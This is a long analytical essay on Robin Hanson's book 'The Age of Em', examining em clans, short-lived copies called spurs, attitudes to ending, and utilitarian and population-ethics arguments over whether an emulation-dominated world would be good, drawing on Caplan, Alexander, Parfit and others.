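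The evidence on personality is stronger. Almlund, Duckworth and colleagues (2011) found that measures of personality predict many life outcomes as well as measures of cognitive ability, even after accounting for family background. They also found that experience and training can change personality. Employers could therefore get some of the conscientiousness they want by training one em well and copying it.

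Marriage is a weaker case, because a good job may make it easier to marry. If employers scanned successful people in mid-career, many would be married, whether or not marriage had helped them work. But Hanson expects later scans to be of young people, most of them single, and employers would have no reason to prefer those likely to marry unless marriage itself made them better workers.

Age would push values in the same direction even without poverty or selection. Most ems would have a subjective age between 50 and a few centuries. Hanson expects them to be more trusting and conscientious than younger people and to prefer peace to excitement. Older people are also more religious in nearly every country, and part of the difference seems to come from ageing itself. Nobody knows whether these trends would continue in a 200-year-old mind.

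### Whether ems would still be recognisably human

Caplan thought selection would go much further than Hanson allows. He asked why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, he argued, most of the book's details would be wrong, because Hanson gets them by assuming ems behave as people usually do.

Caplan also criticised Hanson for exaggerating how much people have changed. He finds Shakespeare's characters at least as believable as those in modern fiction, and sees "a largely constant human nature". Hanson replied that Caplan's two objections seem to conflict. He said his remark about historical change was a tiny point in the introduction, meant for readers who know less history than Caplan, and that little else in the book depends on it.

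He could have gone further, because the forager and farmer theory needs human nature to be fairly constant. If 10,000 years of farming had replaced people's forager inclinations, rich people would have had none to return to. Hanson can therefore be right that the Romans valued different things because they lived in different conditions, even if Caplan recognises himself in Roman historians.

Hanson replied to the concern about robot-like workers that past workers already varied greatly in their hours and obedience, and people today can still understand them by analogy with themselves. He accepts that ems would be somewhat more submissive than workers now. In his interview with Fitch, he said that schools and large organisations already reward people who do as they are told. He said this would probably continue among ems, who would probably also be less creative.

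The disagreement is therefore about how far selection would go. If docility had a correlation of 0.3 with productivity, the average em would be more docile than about 95% of people today, a level that is unusual but familiar. The correlation would have to be nearly 0.6 for the average em to be as docile as the most docile person in a thousand. A correlation that high might be realistic for routine work, but it is much less likely in jobs where workers have to show initiative or tell a manager that a plan is wrong.

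## Clans, short-lived copies and attitudes to death

If about a thousand clans do most of the work and there are trillions of ems, a typical clan has billions of members. Its members all remember the same childhood, and any two of them share every memory up to the moment they split. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or even their identical twins.

Hanson therefore thinks clans would do much of what families, banks, unions and political parties do today. A clan would borrow and invest as a unit, bargain over wages, make purchases for its members and act as a group in politics. It could also buy shares in the firms that employ its members, which would give each side a reason to trust the other.

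Hanson calls a copy made for a short task a spur. When the task is done, the spur ends or retires to a much slower speed. Punishment cannot deter a copy that will end the same day, so clans would be especially useful to the law. Fitch raised the possibility that a spur near its end might secretly break the law to benefit the em it came from. In *The Age of Em*, a clan is legally liable for what its members do, so it has a reason to police them. Outsiders can then trust a copy they have never met, because its clan has a reputation to lose.

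Clans would also give advice. A member facing a decision could learn how it had turned out for thousands of nearly identical ems. Alexander imagined a copy of Elon Musk checking how often copies of Taylor Swift agree to go out with Musks, and finding that they do 87.35% of the time.

The same unity would make clans hard to govern. If every em had one vote, a clan could win an election by making many cheap, slow copies. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed, so that a clan would have to pay for as much hardware as its rivals to get as many votes. Officials would have to monitor ems closely to enforce this. In *Rules*, the book's chapter on law, he says courts would need stronger protection from coalitions than they have now. Clan members might also favour one another as experts, so Hanson thinks ems would rely less on expert judgment.

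### Whether copies would be loyal to each other

Copies of the same person are not guaranteed to be loyal to each other. Two copies of an ambitious lawyer would each want the same promotion for herself. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of notes on gwern.net about a world of genetic clones, predicts deep loyalty within each line of clones. But it also notes that this loyalty could fail, citing Doris Finch, a character in a web serial whose copies betray one another. Ems would share memories as well as genes, so they could predict each other better than clones could, and a selfish em would know how selfish its copies were.

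Hanson told Fitch that he had struggled with how ems would feel about their copies, because no present relationship is much like the one between copies. People readily accept their past and future selves as themselves, but they might see a copy in the next room as a competitor. He expects clans to work hard to prevent this. They might stop members from watching one another, and pass on advice through a voice in the ear so that copies never have to meet.

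Competition between clans should also encourage cooperation within them, because lenders and employers will prefer other clans to one whose members cheat each other. Hanson also expects the em world to favour personalities that are good at governing copies of themselves. This is a good reason to expect the largest clans to be fairly cooperative, but a weaker reason to expect affection between their members, since monitoring and penalties could produce much the same behaviour.

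### What is left for the individual

Belonging to a clan would not make an em feel special, because billions of others belong to it too. Hanson thinks most ems would feel secure in their clan and put their energy into their particular job, team and colleagues. In the largest labour markets, employers would copy whole teams at once. These teams would almost never break up, and their members would socialise mainly with each other and end or retire together.

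Two copies of a team start out identical, but Hanson expects each to quickly develop its own culture. He compared this to living in a house that looks exactly like twenty others, which people may not mind if the others are somewhere else.

Some of the drawbacks for individuals would be new. An em could see roughly how its own career would go by watching older copies in the same job. Fitch pointed out that if employers wanted more copies of one partner in a couple than of the other, some copies would remember a marriage but have no spouse. Hanson also suggests that ems might replace a depressed or lovesick colleague with a version saved before the trouble began, rather than try to cure them. The team would get a healthy colleague back, but the replaced em would be gone, along with its experiences since the save.

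### Why employers would use spurs

If hardware costs $1 an hour, an ordinary em that works 12 hours in 24 costs $2 per working hour, because it also uses hardware while it rests. One that works 10 hours a day with one day off a week costs $2.80. A spur starts out rested and ends before it needs to sleep, so it works nearly all the hours it exists and costs little more than $1 per working hour. Hanson therefore estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three.

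Spurs can even skip short breaks. In a passage Alexander quotes from the book, Hanson says mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute, and rest restores about 1% a minute. An hour's work therefore lowers an em's performance by about 6%, which takes six minutes of rest to recover. A spur that ends after the hour doesn't need that rest, which is one reason Hanson expects many spurs to last about an hour.

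Alexander took the idea further by imagining an em that goes on holiday every day. Each morning its employer makes 1,000 copies, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. At any moment 99.9% of these ems are at work, yet all of them remember a life of constant holidays. Alexander thought these memories would keep the copies cheerful enough to do a full day's work.

In the TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson gave a milder example, a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the past 20 years. In fact, 1,000 copies of the plumber each did a two-hour job every day, and only one went on to the next day. Together the copies spent about 99% of their time working, or 2,000 of every 2,022 hours.

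The drawback of using a spur is that the em that continues does not gain the experience, though the spur can leave a report. Spurs therefore suit work such as routine repairs or, in one of Hanson's examples, a trip to the motor vehicle office. They are much less suited to a long negotiation, because each day's work depends on remembering the day before. Hanson nevertheless expects spurs to do most em work.

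Sometimes the purpose of a short-lived copy is to forget what it learns. In Hanson's TED example, a president wants to invade a country for secret reasons. A copy of the president and a copy of a doubtful citizen go into a sealed "safe", where the president's copy explains everything. Only a yes or no from the citizen's copy comes out, saying whether the reasons were convincing. Similarly, a police spur could search someone's private files and, if it found no crime, end without telling anybody what it had read.

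### How long ems would live

At any one time most ems would be spurs, short-lived copies that remember the life of the em they were copied from. Over 20 years, about 7.3 million of the plumber's copies end after two hours, while one continues throughout. Each copy that ends remembers the plumber's whole life up to that morning.

The ems that continue could live longer than any human has. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that a typical em would experience roughly a century while the economy doubled once, and would then need to retire. An em running at 1,000 times human speed experiences about 83 years in one month. Hanson expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries an em can no longer compete with younger ones. Spurs may postpone this, since the hours they work do not age the main em.

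Retirement can be very cheap because a retired em can run slowly, which takes little hardware. In Alexander's example, an em with $10 in savings would pay $100 a year to run at human speed, but 10 cents a year to run at 1/1000 of that speed. If the $10 earns 1% a year, the interest covers the 10 cents, so the em can go on indefinitely. It will experience about one week every 20 years.

The main danger for slow retirees is probably rapid change in the world around them rather than lack of money, since savers should earn far more than 1% in an economy that doubles every month. If the em era lasts two calendar years, Alexander's retiree experiences less than 18 hours of it. Whatever comes next might not keep the hardware running, and a war could end a retirement within what feels like minutes. Retired ems could live for a very long time only if em civilisation, or its successor, stayed stable.

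Retired ems would also lose status. Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts, who are all around but know little of what is going on and have hardly any influence. He told Fitch that many people are indignant when they hear that a spur will be erased, but object much less if it will only be slowed down. He thinks the second reaction is too relaxed because ems would resent being slowed. It may also be too relaxed because a retired spur running at a millionth of human speed would experience about one minute in two years, so almost its only advantage over an erased spur would be the chance of a later life.

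### The forgotten party

Hanson says that when a spur is about to end, ems would ask "Do I want to remember this?" rather than "Should I die?" He defended this attitude in an essay called *Is Forgotten Party Death?*, which compares the spur's situation to being at a party you won't remember because of a drug you took at the start. He used the same comparison in his TED talk. Towards the end of the night, you could think that you are about to die, because the person who wakes up tomorrow will not remember being you, or that you will carry on tomorrow and just won't remember tonight. Hanson expects spurs to take the second view.

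The British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a case very similar to that of a spur leaving a report for its original in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He had taken sleeping pills that left him awake for a while but erased his memory of the time just before he fell asleep. If he solved a problem during that time, he would have to leave himself a letter, as if writing to another person.

But the party guest wakes up, having lost a memory but no hours of life. A spur stops, although it could have continued if someone had kept paying for its hardware. Thomas Nagel argued in "Death" (1970) that death is bad for people because it deprives them of the good things that more life would have brought. By that standard, a spur seems to lose a great deal when it stops.

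Parfit would reply that the spur's loss is small because someone else will live almost exactly the life it would have had. He imagined a machine that makes a copy of him on Mars but damages his heart, leaving him a few days to live on Earth. He argued that dying while the copy lived on would be about as good as ordinary survival. He thought what matters is that someone in the future has the right psychological links to you, such as your memories and intentions, not whether that person is strictly you.

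In "Survival and Identity" (1976), David Lewis argued instead that when one person seems to become two, there were two people all along, who shared a single life until they split. Parfit objected by asking what happens if one of them dies soon afterwards, which is a spur's situation. Lewis later answered that before the split, neither person can wish for their own survival alone, only that "we" survive. That wish comes true if it means that at least one of them survives.

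Lewis's answer helps explain why an em might calmly agree to make a spur and then feel differently as the spur. Before the split, the em can look forward to tomorrow because one of its successors will be there. Afterwards, the spur can think about itself separately, and it knows it won't be there tomorrow. Hanson notes that most ems would remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for. That memory may help a spur accept its situation, but the em who agreed had more to look forward to than the spur does.

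The party comparison is fairly convincing for a spur that has existed for an hour. If Parfit is right, it becomes less convincing the longer a copy lives, because more of its memories and plans exist nowhere else. Alexander suggested that thousands of copies of an em could pool their retirement savings, after which all but one, chosen at random, would disappear. By then each might have decades of memories that the survivor lacks, which is much more to lose than memories of a party. Hanson writes that older minds must "end (die)" or retire. He leaves open whether diverging copies become different people gradually or at some definite point.

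### Whether their calm would prove anything

Hanson predicts that ems would think of a spur, or short-lived copy, as part of a larger self "not because it's philosophically correct, but because it helps them get along". He does not claim to have settled whether they would be right. Alexander similarly argued from selection that at least some ems will think this way and volunteer for short tasks, and that the economy will leave the others behind.

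This selection could be strong, because an em that refuses to end costs two or three times as much per hour of work as a spur, and so has to be two or three times as productive to compete for the same short tasks. It has a much better chance in jobs that depend on memory. In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Anders Sandberg asked what small change in the assumptions would "make lives precious". One change that would help is if most valuable work took months and could not be split into separate hours, because employers would then have to keep their workers.

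Selection is a good reason to expect spurs to do their work and end without resisting, but a weaker reason to expect them to be calm, because employers would also keep copying a frightened em that worked just as well. Dread probably interferes with most work, so many spurs might really be calm. But employers would choose calm minds whether or not ending was a loss, so the spurs' calm wouldn't show that they lose nothing by ending.

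Ems also could not learn from experience that ending is harmless. After 20 years, the plumber remembers about 7,300 mornings when he made copies and turned out to be the one who continued, but he has no memories from the millions of copies that ended.

Ems would still worry about what happens to their copies. Hanson expects them to fear the theft of their minds much more than the end of one copy, partly because a thief could torture the stolen copy. These attitudes are consistent if ems care whether a copy suffers but not whether it continues, and would be harder to explain if they didn't care what a copy experiences.

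The spur's own opinion would be better evidence than its original's. *Rules* suggests that the law could find out what an erased em wanted by asking close copies that still exist, but they would be poor witnesses here because they have not faced erasure themselves. Somebody could instead ask each spur for its opinion just before it ended, and offer it retirement at a thousandth of human speed, at a cost of a tenth of a cent an hour. If nearly all of them refused, even in clans not selected for short tasks, Hanson's description of their attitude would be much more convincing.

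## Hanson's judgment of the em world and the reasons for it

Hanson has repeatedly denied that he is recommending the em world. "I'm not advocating for this world," he told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy a month after the book came out. When Fitch asked him for a persuasive case for welcoming it, he compared himself to a traveller back from a foreign country, whom people at home distrust if he seems to like the foreigners too much. He said the most he could hope was that readers would find this future less bad than they had expected.

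He has still made several favourable judgments. On the book's website, Hanson writes that to most ems "it seems good to be an em". In his summary of the book's evaluation chapter, he rates the em world well on how warm and moral its people are and on how many creatures find their lives worth living. He also recommends speeding up research on models of brain cells. This doesn't necessarily mean he wants ems to come sooner, since he thinks they would arrive abruptly and without warning if cell models were the last technology to be ready.

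Hanson's plainest statement came in an online discussion before the book. When somebody asked whether people should work to bring about the em world or to avoid it, he said it depended on the alternative. Asked to compare it with life now, he said that the em era would add trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and that the ems would have "a similar quality of life". He wrote, "That sounds good to me." He also thought that people might make ems arrive a bit sooner or more smoothly, but that they could not choose between ems, other AI and neither.

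Caplan complained on Econlib that Hanson routinely presents the em era favourably and then, when challenged, protests that he is only describing it. Hanson had written, "It isn't my job to make readers like the age of em." Caplan has a point about the book's tone, but a forecaster can have an opinion about a forecast without basing the forecast on that opinion. Hanson's opinion is fairly consistent. He thinks the em world would be good, and he accepts that readers who reject it may be staying true to their core values.

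### What his ratings measure

In June 2016, on Econlib, Caplan asked Hanson to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the em era as the book describes it, and an em era that ends in human extinction within a calendar year. Because Caplan had asked about extinction, Hanson took him to want the value of the entire future, and rated that instead. He gave a 2 to a future in which humans continue without any AI until they naturally go extinct. He gave a 5 to reaching the em stage with a decent chance of continuing further, and a 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year later.

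So Hanson rated neither the present nor the em era on its own. The three-point gap could come entirely from whatever follows the ems, so someone who thought the em era itself was mildly bad could give the same scores if they thought it made a long and good future more likely. The scale's 0 is the worst possible future, not a future with no value, so the 5 can't be read as two and a half times as good as the 2. Only the gaps between scores can be compared. The extinction of biological humans lowers the score by 0.1, one thirtieth of the gain from reaching the em stage.

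Caplan was appalled that Hanson treated human extinction as a minor cost. Hanson replied in a comment on Econlib that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm" if the total value of the future is huge, as he believes it is. The arithmetic is correct, but the scores also imply that if humanity has a 50% chance of reaching the em stage, raising that chance to 52% would be worth it even if biological humans were then certain to die out a year after ems arrived. This is because 52% of 2.9 points is slightly more than 50% of 3. Hanson did not draw this conclusion, and scores from a blog comment may not be precise enough to support it.

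### Warm and moral people

Hanson takes up the question in the *Choices* chapter of *The Age of Em*. He notes that people who care only about the near future will rate the em era zero however it turns out. He says people who care mainly about the very distant future should judge it by its effect on later ages, which he leaves out of the book. The chapter therefore evaluates the em era itself, which the ratings he gave Caplan did not.

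Hanson begins with the standard that most people seem to use. In 2013, Bain and colleagues asked people to evaluate possible societies of 2050. The respondents cared most about benevolence, meaning how honest, sincere, warm, caring and friendly people would be. They cared a little about things like equality, self-discipline and the environment, and hardly at all about population, pleasure, wealth, freedom or disease.

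Some of Hanson's forecasts suggest that ems would score well. Employers would favour agreeable workers, and most ems would be at an age when people lie less, commit fewer crimes and trust others more. But he also expects ems to flatter their bosses more, criticise them less, and manipulate their expressions to hide their thoughts from outsiders, so anyone who values honesty and sincerity most might rate them lower.

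Hanson also questions what this standard measures. He suggests that people think about the far future abstractly, and that abstract thinking partly serves to make a good impression. They show that they respect today's norms by asking whether future people follow them. If he is right, a high score is weak evidence that the em world would be good for anyone. The study participants' approval also would not support the utilitarian case, which depends on population and pleasure, because they gave both so little weight.

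### The utilitarian case

Hanson does not lay out this case step by step, but his remarks supply four premises:

1. Ems would be poor, but without the hunger, pain and squalor that make poverty bad.
2. Productive people are happier, so a population selected for productivity would be fairly happy.
3. Other things being equal, a world with more lives worth living is better.
4. The people who live a life are good judges of whether it is worth living.

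If all four are true, adding trillions of ems to a world of well-off humans makes that world better. A critic who accepts the forecast has to reject at least one of the four or add a consideration that they leave out.

### Poverty without hunger

Hanson writes in *The Age of Em* that "poor" ems need not suffer physical hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or grime, a claim Caplan disputes on Econlib. In the comments under *Superintelligence 18*, a post for a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson likewise wrote that ems would be poor only in the sense of having to work many hours to survive, and that their appearance and surroundings would look very luxurious to us.

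Another commenter replied that luxurious surroundings can give only so much pleasure. A third thought that ems who ignored the scenery and focused entirely on their jobs would outcompete those who enjoyed it. Hanson answered that a virtual office must not be too distracting but could still be luxurious. He is probably right, since a fine virtual view costs little compared with the computer needed to run an em.

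Poverty is also bad in ways that have little to do with the body. A poor person has few savings and few choices, and losing a job can be a disaster. An em whose wage barely covers its hardware would be in the same position. Ems would also still get tired. They may have no physical aches, but Hanson's argument for short-lived copies assumes that their minds perform worse as they work.

In the book, Hanson also points out that almost all animals that ever lived, almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and a billion people today have lived near subsistence, as ems would. Caplan asked whether a middle-class American parent would feel better on hearing that their child was destined for this fate. Hanson replied that he had called the fact "worth remembering", which is different from telling people not to worry. But the comparison shows only that poverty is common. The list of missing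 hardships is a better argument because it identifies what made past poverty miserable and explains why ems could escape it. Caplan's main objection to the list is that employers might threaten ems with pain, and the strength of that objection depends on whether ems are free to quit.

### Whether productive people are happier

People who do well at work may be happier because happiness makes them more productive, because success makes them happy, or because good health makes them both happy and productive. If successful people are happy because they earn more and rank higher than others, ems would gain little happiness from being productive, since nearly all of them would be equally accomplished and equally paid. But if happiness raises output, employers who wanted output would choose happy workers even if they didn't care about happiness.

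Experiments support the second possibility. In *Happiness and Productivity*, Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015) paid people according to how much they produced and made a randomly chosen group happier beforehand. That group was about 12% more productive. The random choice rules out the possibility that its members were simply healthier or more talented. According to a Social Market Foundation briefing, the experiments involved more than 700 participants, and the researchers raised their mood with a ten-minute comedy clip or with drinks. In a fourth experiment, the researchers looked at people who had suffered a bereavement or a serious illness in the family, and found that lower happiness went with lower productivity.

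A 12% difference would be decisive in Hanson's labour market, where a lawyer who drafts even 10% fewer contracts than the best one may not earn enough to pay for her hardware. Employers would therefore copy a cheerful lawyer rather than an otherwise identical one in a neutral mood.

They could also produce the cheerfulness with little lost working time. An ordinary worker who spends ten minutes on a comedy clip needs about 83 minutes of more productive work to make up the lost time. An em could watch the clip once, and its employer could then make a thousand copies that all start the day amused.

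The experiments are limited evidence about ems, though. They lifted people's mood only briefly, before those people returned to ordinary lives. They also compared groups that were alike apart from mood, whereas employers would be choosing between very different minds, and would hire a gloomy lawyer who drafts 20% more contracts than her cheerful rival.

Some of Hanson's own forecasts point the same way. Fitch noted that Hanson expects workers to be most productive under moderate stress. Hanson also imagines artistic industries cultivating ems with bipolar disorder and copying them just as a manic phase begins. Employers would look for whatever state of mind gets the most work done in each job. That would often be a good mood, because misery is distracting, but it might not be.

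The effect of long hours is harder to judge. *Superintelligence 18* reports Bostrom's view that it is not obvious whether emulations would be happy working all the time. They might be, because employers would probably select people who like work, and ems would be free of injury and some other common causes of unhappiness. But happiness evolved because it was useful to our ancestors, and it might not be useful to a worker with no rest to look forward to. Ordinary people cut their working hours when they became rich enough, which suggests that most would dislike an em's schedule. Hanson, however, expects most ems to be copies of exceptional people, some of whom choose to work such hours today.

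Short-lived copies, or spurs, complicate this further. A spur may work for only two hours and remember years of leisure, so it could be content on a schedule that would exhaust the plumber or lawyer it was copied from. Its happiness would depend on how it felt during those two hours, regardless of how a lifetime of 12-hour days would affect someone.

### Whether more lives make a better world

Suppose a life at 0 is neutral for the person living it, and a life at 8 is very good. Ten billion humans live at 8. Then ten trillion ems come into existence with lives at 1, and the humans are unaffected.

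| | Without ems | With ems |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10 billion at 8 | 10 billion at 8 |
| Ems | none | 10 trillion at 1 |
| Total well-being | 80 billion | 10,080 billion |
| Average well-being | 8 | about 1.007 |

The world with ems is far better if populations are judged by their total well-being (the total view), but far worse if they are judged by well-being per person (the average view). The ems bring the average down, even though no human has lost anything and every em has a life slightly better than neutral.

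The average view also has strange consequences. In a world where everyone's life is at −10, adding people whose lives are at −5 would count as an improvement, although all the new people suffer. But the total view leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Kent (2017) points out in *Replication Ethics* that this clashes with many people's intuitions, including Parfit's.

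One can also reach this conclusion without assuming the total view. The argument starts with the ten billion humans at 8. Adding ten trillion ems at 1 harms nobody, so it seems not to make the world worse. Moving everyone to 1.01 then seems to be an improvement. The humans lose a great deal and each em gains very little, but total well-being rises to about 10,110 billion, the average rises slightly, and everyone is equal. If both steps are right, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than the original ten billion flourishing humans. According to Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's later blog, the philosopher William MacAskill calls the assumption behind the second step "non-anti-egalitarianism", the view that equality is not so bad in itself that one should make the world worse off on average to avoid it.

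Hanson's forecast includes only the first of these two steps, because the humans keep their investments and grow richer, and nobody levels them down. A reader can therefore welcome the ems and avoid the repugnant conclusion by rejecting the levelling step. This defence does not cover the 4.9 rating, because in that case the biological humans are gone. If the ems' lives are barely worth living, preferring that future to one of flourishing humans is close to what Parfit found repugnant.

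But Hanson said ems' lives would be of similar quality to human lives, not barely worth living. If the ems in the table were also at 8, the average would stay at 8 while the total rose about a thousandfold, and the two views would no longer conflict. If the ems were below zero, the em world would be worse on both views. So the choice between total and average matters only if ems' lives are good but worse than ours, and much of the disagreement is about how good they would be.

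Hanson's thinking is nevertheless hard to separate from the total view. When a commenter on *Superintelligence 18* proposed universal abundance, Hanson replied that this would require strict population limits, which would mean abundance for those who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who do not yet exist. Many people will find that odd, because someone who never exists cannot be poor. A commenter on Overcoming Bias asked who is worse off when people fail to have children. A defender of the total view can answer that the world may contain less good than it could have even if nobody is worse off.

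In one calendar year, a trillion kilo-ems would live through 1,000 trillion subjective years, about 125,000 times as many as eight billion humans would. In a simple sum of well-being across all those years, small changes in ems' lives would outweigh anything that happens to biological people.

Even so, the total view does not automatically favour unlimited copying. In the example of the contract lawyers, whose hardware costs $1 an hour, employers want 4,000 copies at a wage of $5 and 8,000 at a wage of $1. Each copy has $4 an hour to spend on itself at the higher wage and nothing to spare at the lower one. If well-being is measured in dollars and an hour lived at the bare wage is worth *b*, the smaller population has total well-being of 4,000 × (*b* + 4) an hour and the larger one has 8,000 × *b*. The larger population has the higher total only if *b* is more than 4, meaning that an hour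 of bare existence is worth more than $4 of spending money. This comparison ignores clients' gains from cheaper contracts, but it shows that competition need not produce the greatest total well-being, because it adds copies until the last one can just pay for its hardware.

Another question is how to count copies. Kent imagines running the same conscious life N times, with identical experiences, and asks whether this is worth about N times as much as running it once. It might instead be worth roughly the same, because only one life has taken place, in a physically unusual way.

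Copies of an em lead separate lives from the moment they split, so they are not exact repeats. The plumber who makes 1,000 copies a day for two-hour jobs produces about 14.6 million hours of work in 20 years, or nearly 1,700 years of experience, and each job differs a little from the others. All those years count if value depends on the amount of experience, but thousands of very similar jobs may add much less if value depends partly on variety. In that case, a population of trillions drawn mostly from about a thousand people would lose much of its apparent advantage.

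### Wanting to live and living well

Hanson counts creatures who find their lives worth living, so the ems' own verdicts matter to his judgment. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, challenged this with a case he called "Malthusian copying". Competition favours ems who want to exist and will work for a bare wage, because the others disappear from the population, but it doesn't directly favour ems who enjoy existing. Pay also varies with luck, and an em with no savings may not survive a bad month. Armstrong worried that this could produce a huge population of unhappy minds who desperately want to live and keep dying.

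Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to think most animals and most humans in history had lives not worth living. If so, he said, Armstrong would most want to stop change enough to keep people like himself dominant. Armstrong answered that he would prefer those lives to have been better rather than more numerous. He said he would gladly accept a world without mathematicians, men or any copy of himself to avoid the Malthusian one. That rebuts the suggestion that he only wanted successors like himself, but it doesn't settle whether a large number of modest lives can improve a world that already contains good ones.

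Hanson said that any competitive future contains a lot of death if one defines the word broadly enough, but that individuals need not often feel terror. He thought this depended on framing and psychology. His answer addresses fear more than the loss to an em who wanted to keep living.

Hanson's early work gives Armstrong some support. In 1994 Hanson predicted that once values had evolved, most uploads would value life "even when life is hard or short". If selection would make ems value their lives whatever those lives were like, an em's statement that it values its life is weak evidence that the life is good.

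The example of the contract lawyers shows how strong this effect could be. Only ten of the 1,000 candidates accepted copying, and their copies filled all 8,000 jobs. If the other 990 refused because they thought the life would not be worth living, a later survey of ems might still find unanimous approval. The ten may be right about their own lives, but their approval would not show that the other 990 were wrong about theirs, or that a typical reader would be happy as an em.

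The commenter on Overcoming Bias made a related objection, taking Hanson's test for a life worth living to be whether the person wants to die. The commenter argued that if everyone believed suicide led to eternal torture, nobody would choose it, and every life would pass the test however badly others treated the person. Hanson expects ems usually to have a right to suicide, so fear of the law would not distort their choice. But he also expects them to be more religious than people are now, so religious fear could still distort it.

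Hanson has discussed the gap between what people want and what makes them happy. In a post that Caplan quotes and disagrees with on Econlib, Hanson notes that people expect to choose money over sleep, leisure, friends and family even when they expect the choice to make them less happy. If Hanson is right, an em might accept being copied again, or another century of work, and be no happier for it.

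Marsh (2014), in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, argues that if people are unreliable judges of their own happiness, many may be poorly placed to decide whether to create someone else. An em who agrees to be copied has an advantage over most parents, because it knows exactly what sort of mind it is creating. But if it is wrong about its own happiness, all of its copies would inherit the mistake.

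Ems' opinions of their own lives still count as evidence. An em knows things about its life that an outsider cannot, and a critic who overrules trillions of contented people needs a good reason. Their opinions would be stronger evidence if they matched how ems felt from hour to hour, and if they stayed the same when ems were offered a cheap and pleasant retirement. The best reply to Armstrong is probably that unhappy ems would work less well, so selection would favour happiness along with the will to live. On that reply, the case for believing ems who say they are content depends heavily on the link between mood and output, and much less on what they say.

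### Parents and descendants

Hanson also makes a more modest appeal to ems' opinions, in which he asks only for a fair hearing. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares people who reject the em future to parents who disown a child for betraying their values. He accepts that parents may have values deep enough to justify this. But before they disown a son for refusing to fight in a war, or for working for a cigarette company, they should ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is really one of their core values, or an opinion they picked up to support something they care about more.

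Hanson applies this to history. Foragers often criticised nearby farmers, and farmers criticised industrial life. Most people now would advise those ancestors to look closely at their descendants' lives before rejecting them. In a passage of the book quoted by Slate Star Codex, Hanson asks readers to do the same for ems by considering what they enjoy and take pride in, and what they dislike about our era. He said that if people still felt compelled to disown their descendants afterwards, he could not confidently say they were wrong.

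This is sound advice against hasty disgust. Some objections to the em world may well be about unfamiliar customs. A reader who dislikes the idea of working 12 hours a day might dislike it less after learning that the work is absorbing and the worker never has a headache. Alexander answers that people may defend their own values even when they know those values are provincial.

The comparison is weaker as a reason to approve of the em world. Disowning a child can harm someone who already exists, but ems do not exist yet, so creating them is more like deciding whether to have a child, and in what conditions. A couple can reasonably decline to have a child who would be poor, even if the child would be glad to be alive and they would love it once it was born.

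Listening to one's children also works partly because nobody selected them for approving of the lives they lead. Parents can also hear from children who regret joining the army or taking the cigarette job. Employers would stop copying ems who regretted em life if the regret made them less productive or less willing to be copied. A visitor from our time would therefore hear fewer complaints than em life might warrant.

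Hanson told Fitch that a farmer two centuries ago could have sent his children to the city to learn industrial ways, and that people now can hope their children will become ems. Through the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he advised readers to consider teaching their children to be willing to emigrate to the new civilisation. But cities had room for millions of farmers' children, whereas Hanson expects about a thousand people to supply most em workers. Nearly every parent who followed his advice would therefore have children who stayed among the retired humans, while most em workers would be copies of other people's children.

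## Reviewers who object that ems would lack what we value

In his May 2016 review on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander agreed that ems would be numerous, comfortable and glad to be alive, but still thought their world would be a bad successor to ours. He granted that a utilitarian would find it hard to object to people who are happy working eighteen hours a day because the economy selected people who feel that way. (Hanson estimates about twelve hours.) Alexander thinks a world can lack things that matter even if nobody in it is unhappy.

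### Alexander's argument

Alexander finds it infuriating that many people approve in advance of whatever values the future brings. They reason that their traditionalist ancestors would have been wrong to condemn racial equality, open sexuality and secularism. But Alexander believes they are picturing values only slightly more progressive than their own, which are easy to approve of.

Alexander uses a science fiction story he once read to test whether people can approve of all future values. The story's future had the usual starships and abundance, but rape was legal and people regarded opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for even imagining this. Yet anyone who approved of all future values would have to approve of these too. Alexander thinks people who shout down such stories have approved only of the futures they already liked.

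The history behind this attitude is also weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who judges past changes by today's values will nearly always find that things improved, because those changes led to today's values. People in the story's future could see the same steady progress in their own past.

Alexander gives Hanson credit for describing a more unsettling future, but is less sure Hanson deserves credit for not being upset by it. The em world has little crime, enough food and full employment, but so does Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a novel in which the state breeds and conditions people for their jobs and keeps them content with a drug. Most readers who call Huxley's world a dystopia accept that its citizens are content, but think people also value other things. Alexander says the whole purpose of dystopian fiction is to make this point.

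The parallel is close, since in both worlds people like their work because someone chose to create people who would like it. But Huxley's state stunts children to fit them for dull jobs, whereas the first ems are copies of adults who grew up normally and agreed to be scanned. A reader could condemn Huxley's state for what it does to children and still accept the ems.

Another reviewer drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same novel. *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016), an unsigned review published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, notes that much of what Huxley feared is now commonplace, including mass consumerism, drugs for happiness and freer sex. Most people would still choose life today over life in the 1930s, and the reviewer expects attitudes to ems to shift in a similar way. But people may prefer the present more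 for its antibiotics and higher incomes than for its consumerism. Alexander could also accept the prediction, because people whose values have drifted will usually think their new values are right.

Alexander does not argue that his own values are better by some neutral standard. He agrees that our ancestors would have been as horrified by our era as some people now are by the em era. He then asks whether people can admit that their values are provincial and arbitrary and still defend them at any cost. He calls this the Lovecraftian argument, after H. P. Lovecraft, whose horror stories set human concerns against an indifferent universe.

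This kind of loyalty is common. A Welsh speaker knows they would have loved a different language if they had been born in Portugal. They can still work hard to keep Welsh alive without believing it is better than Portuguese.

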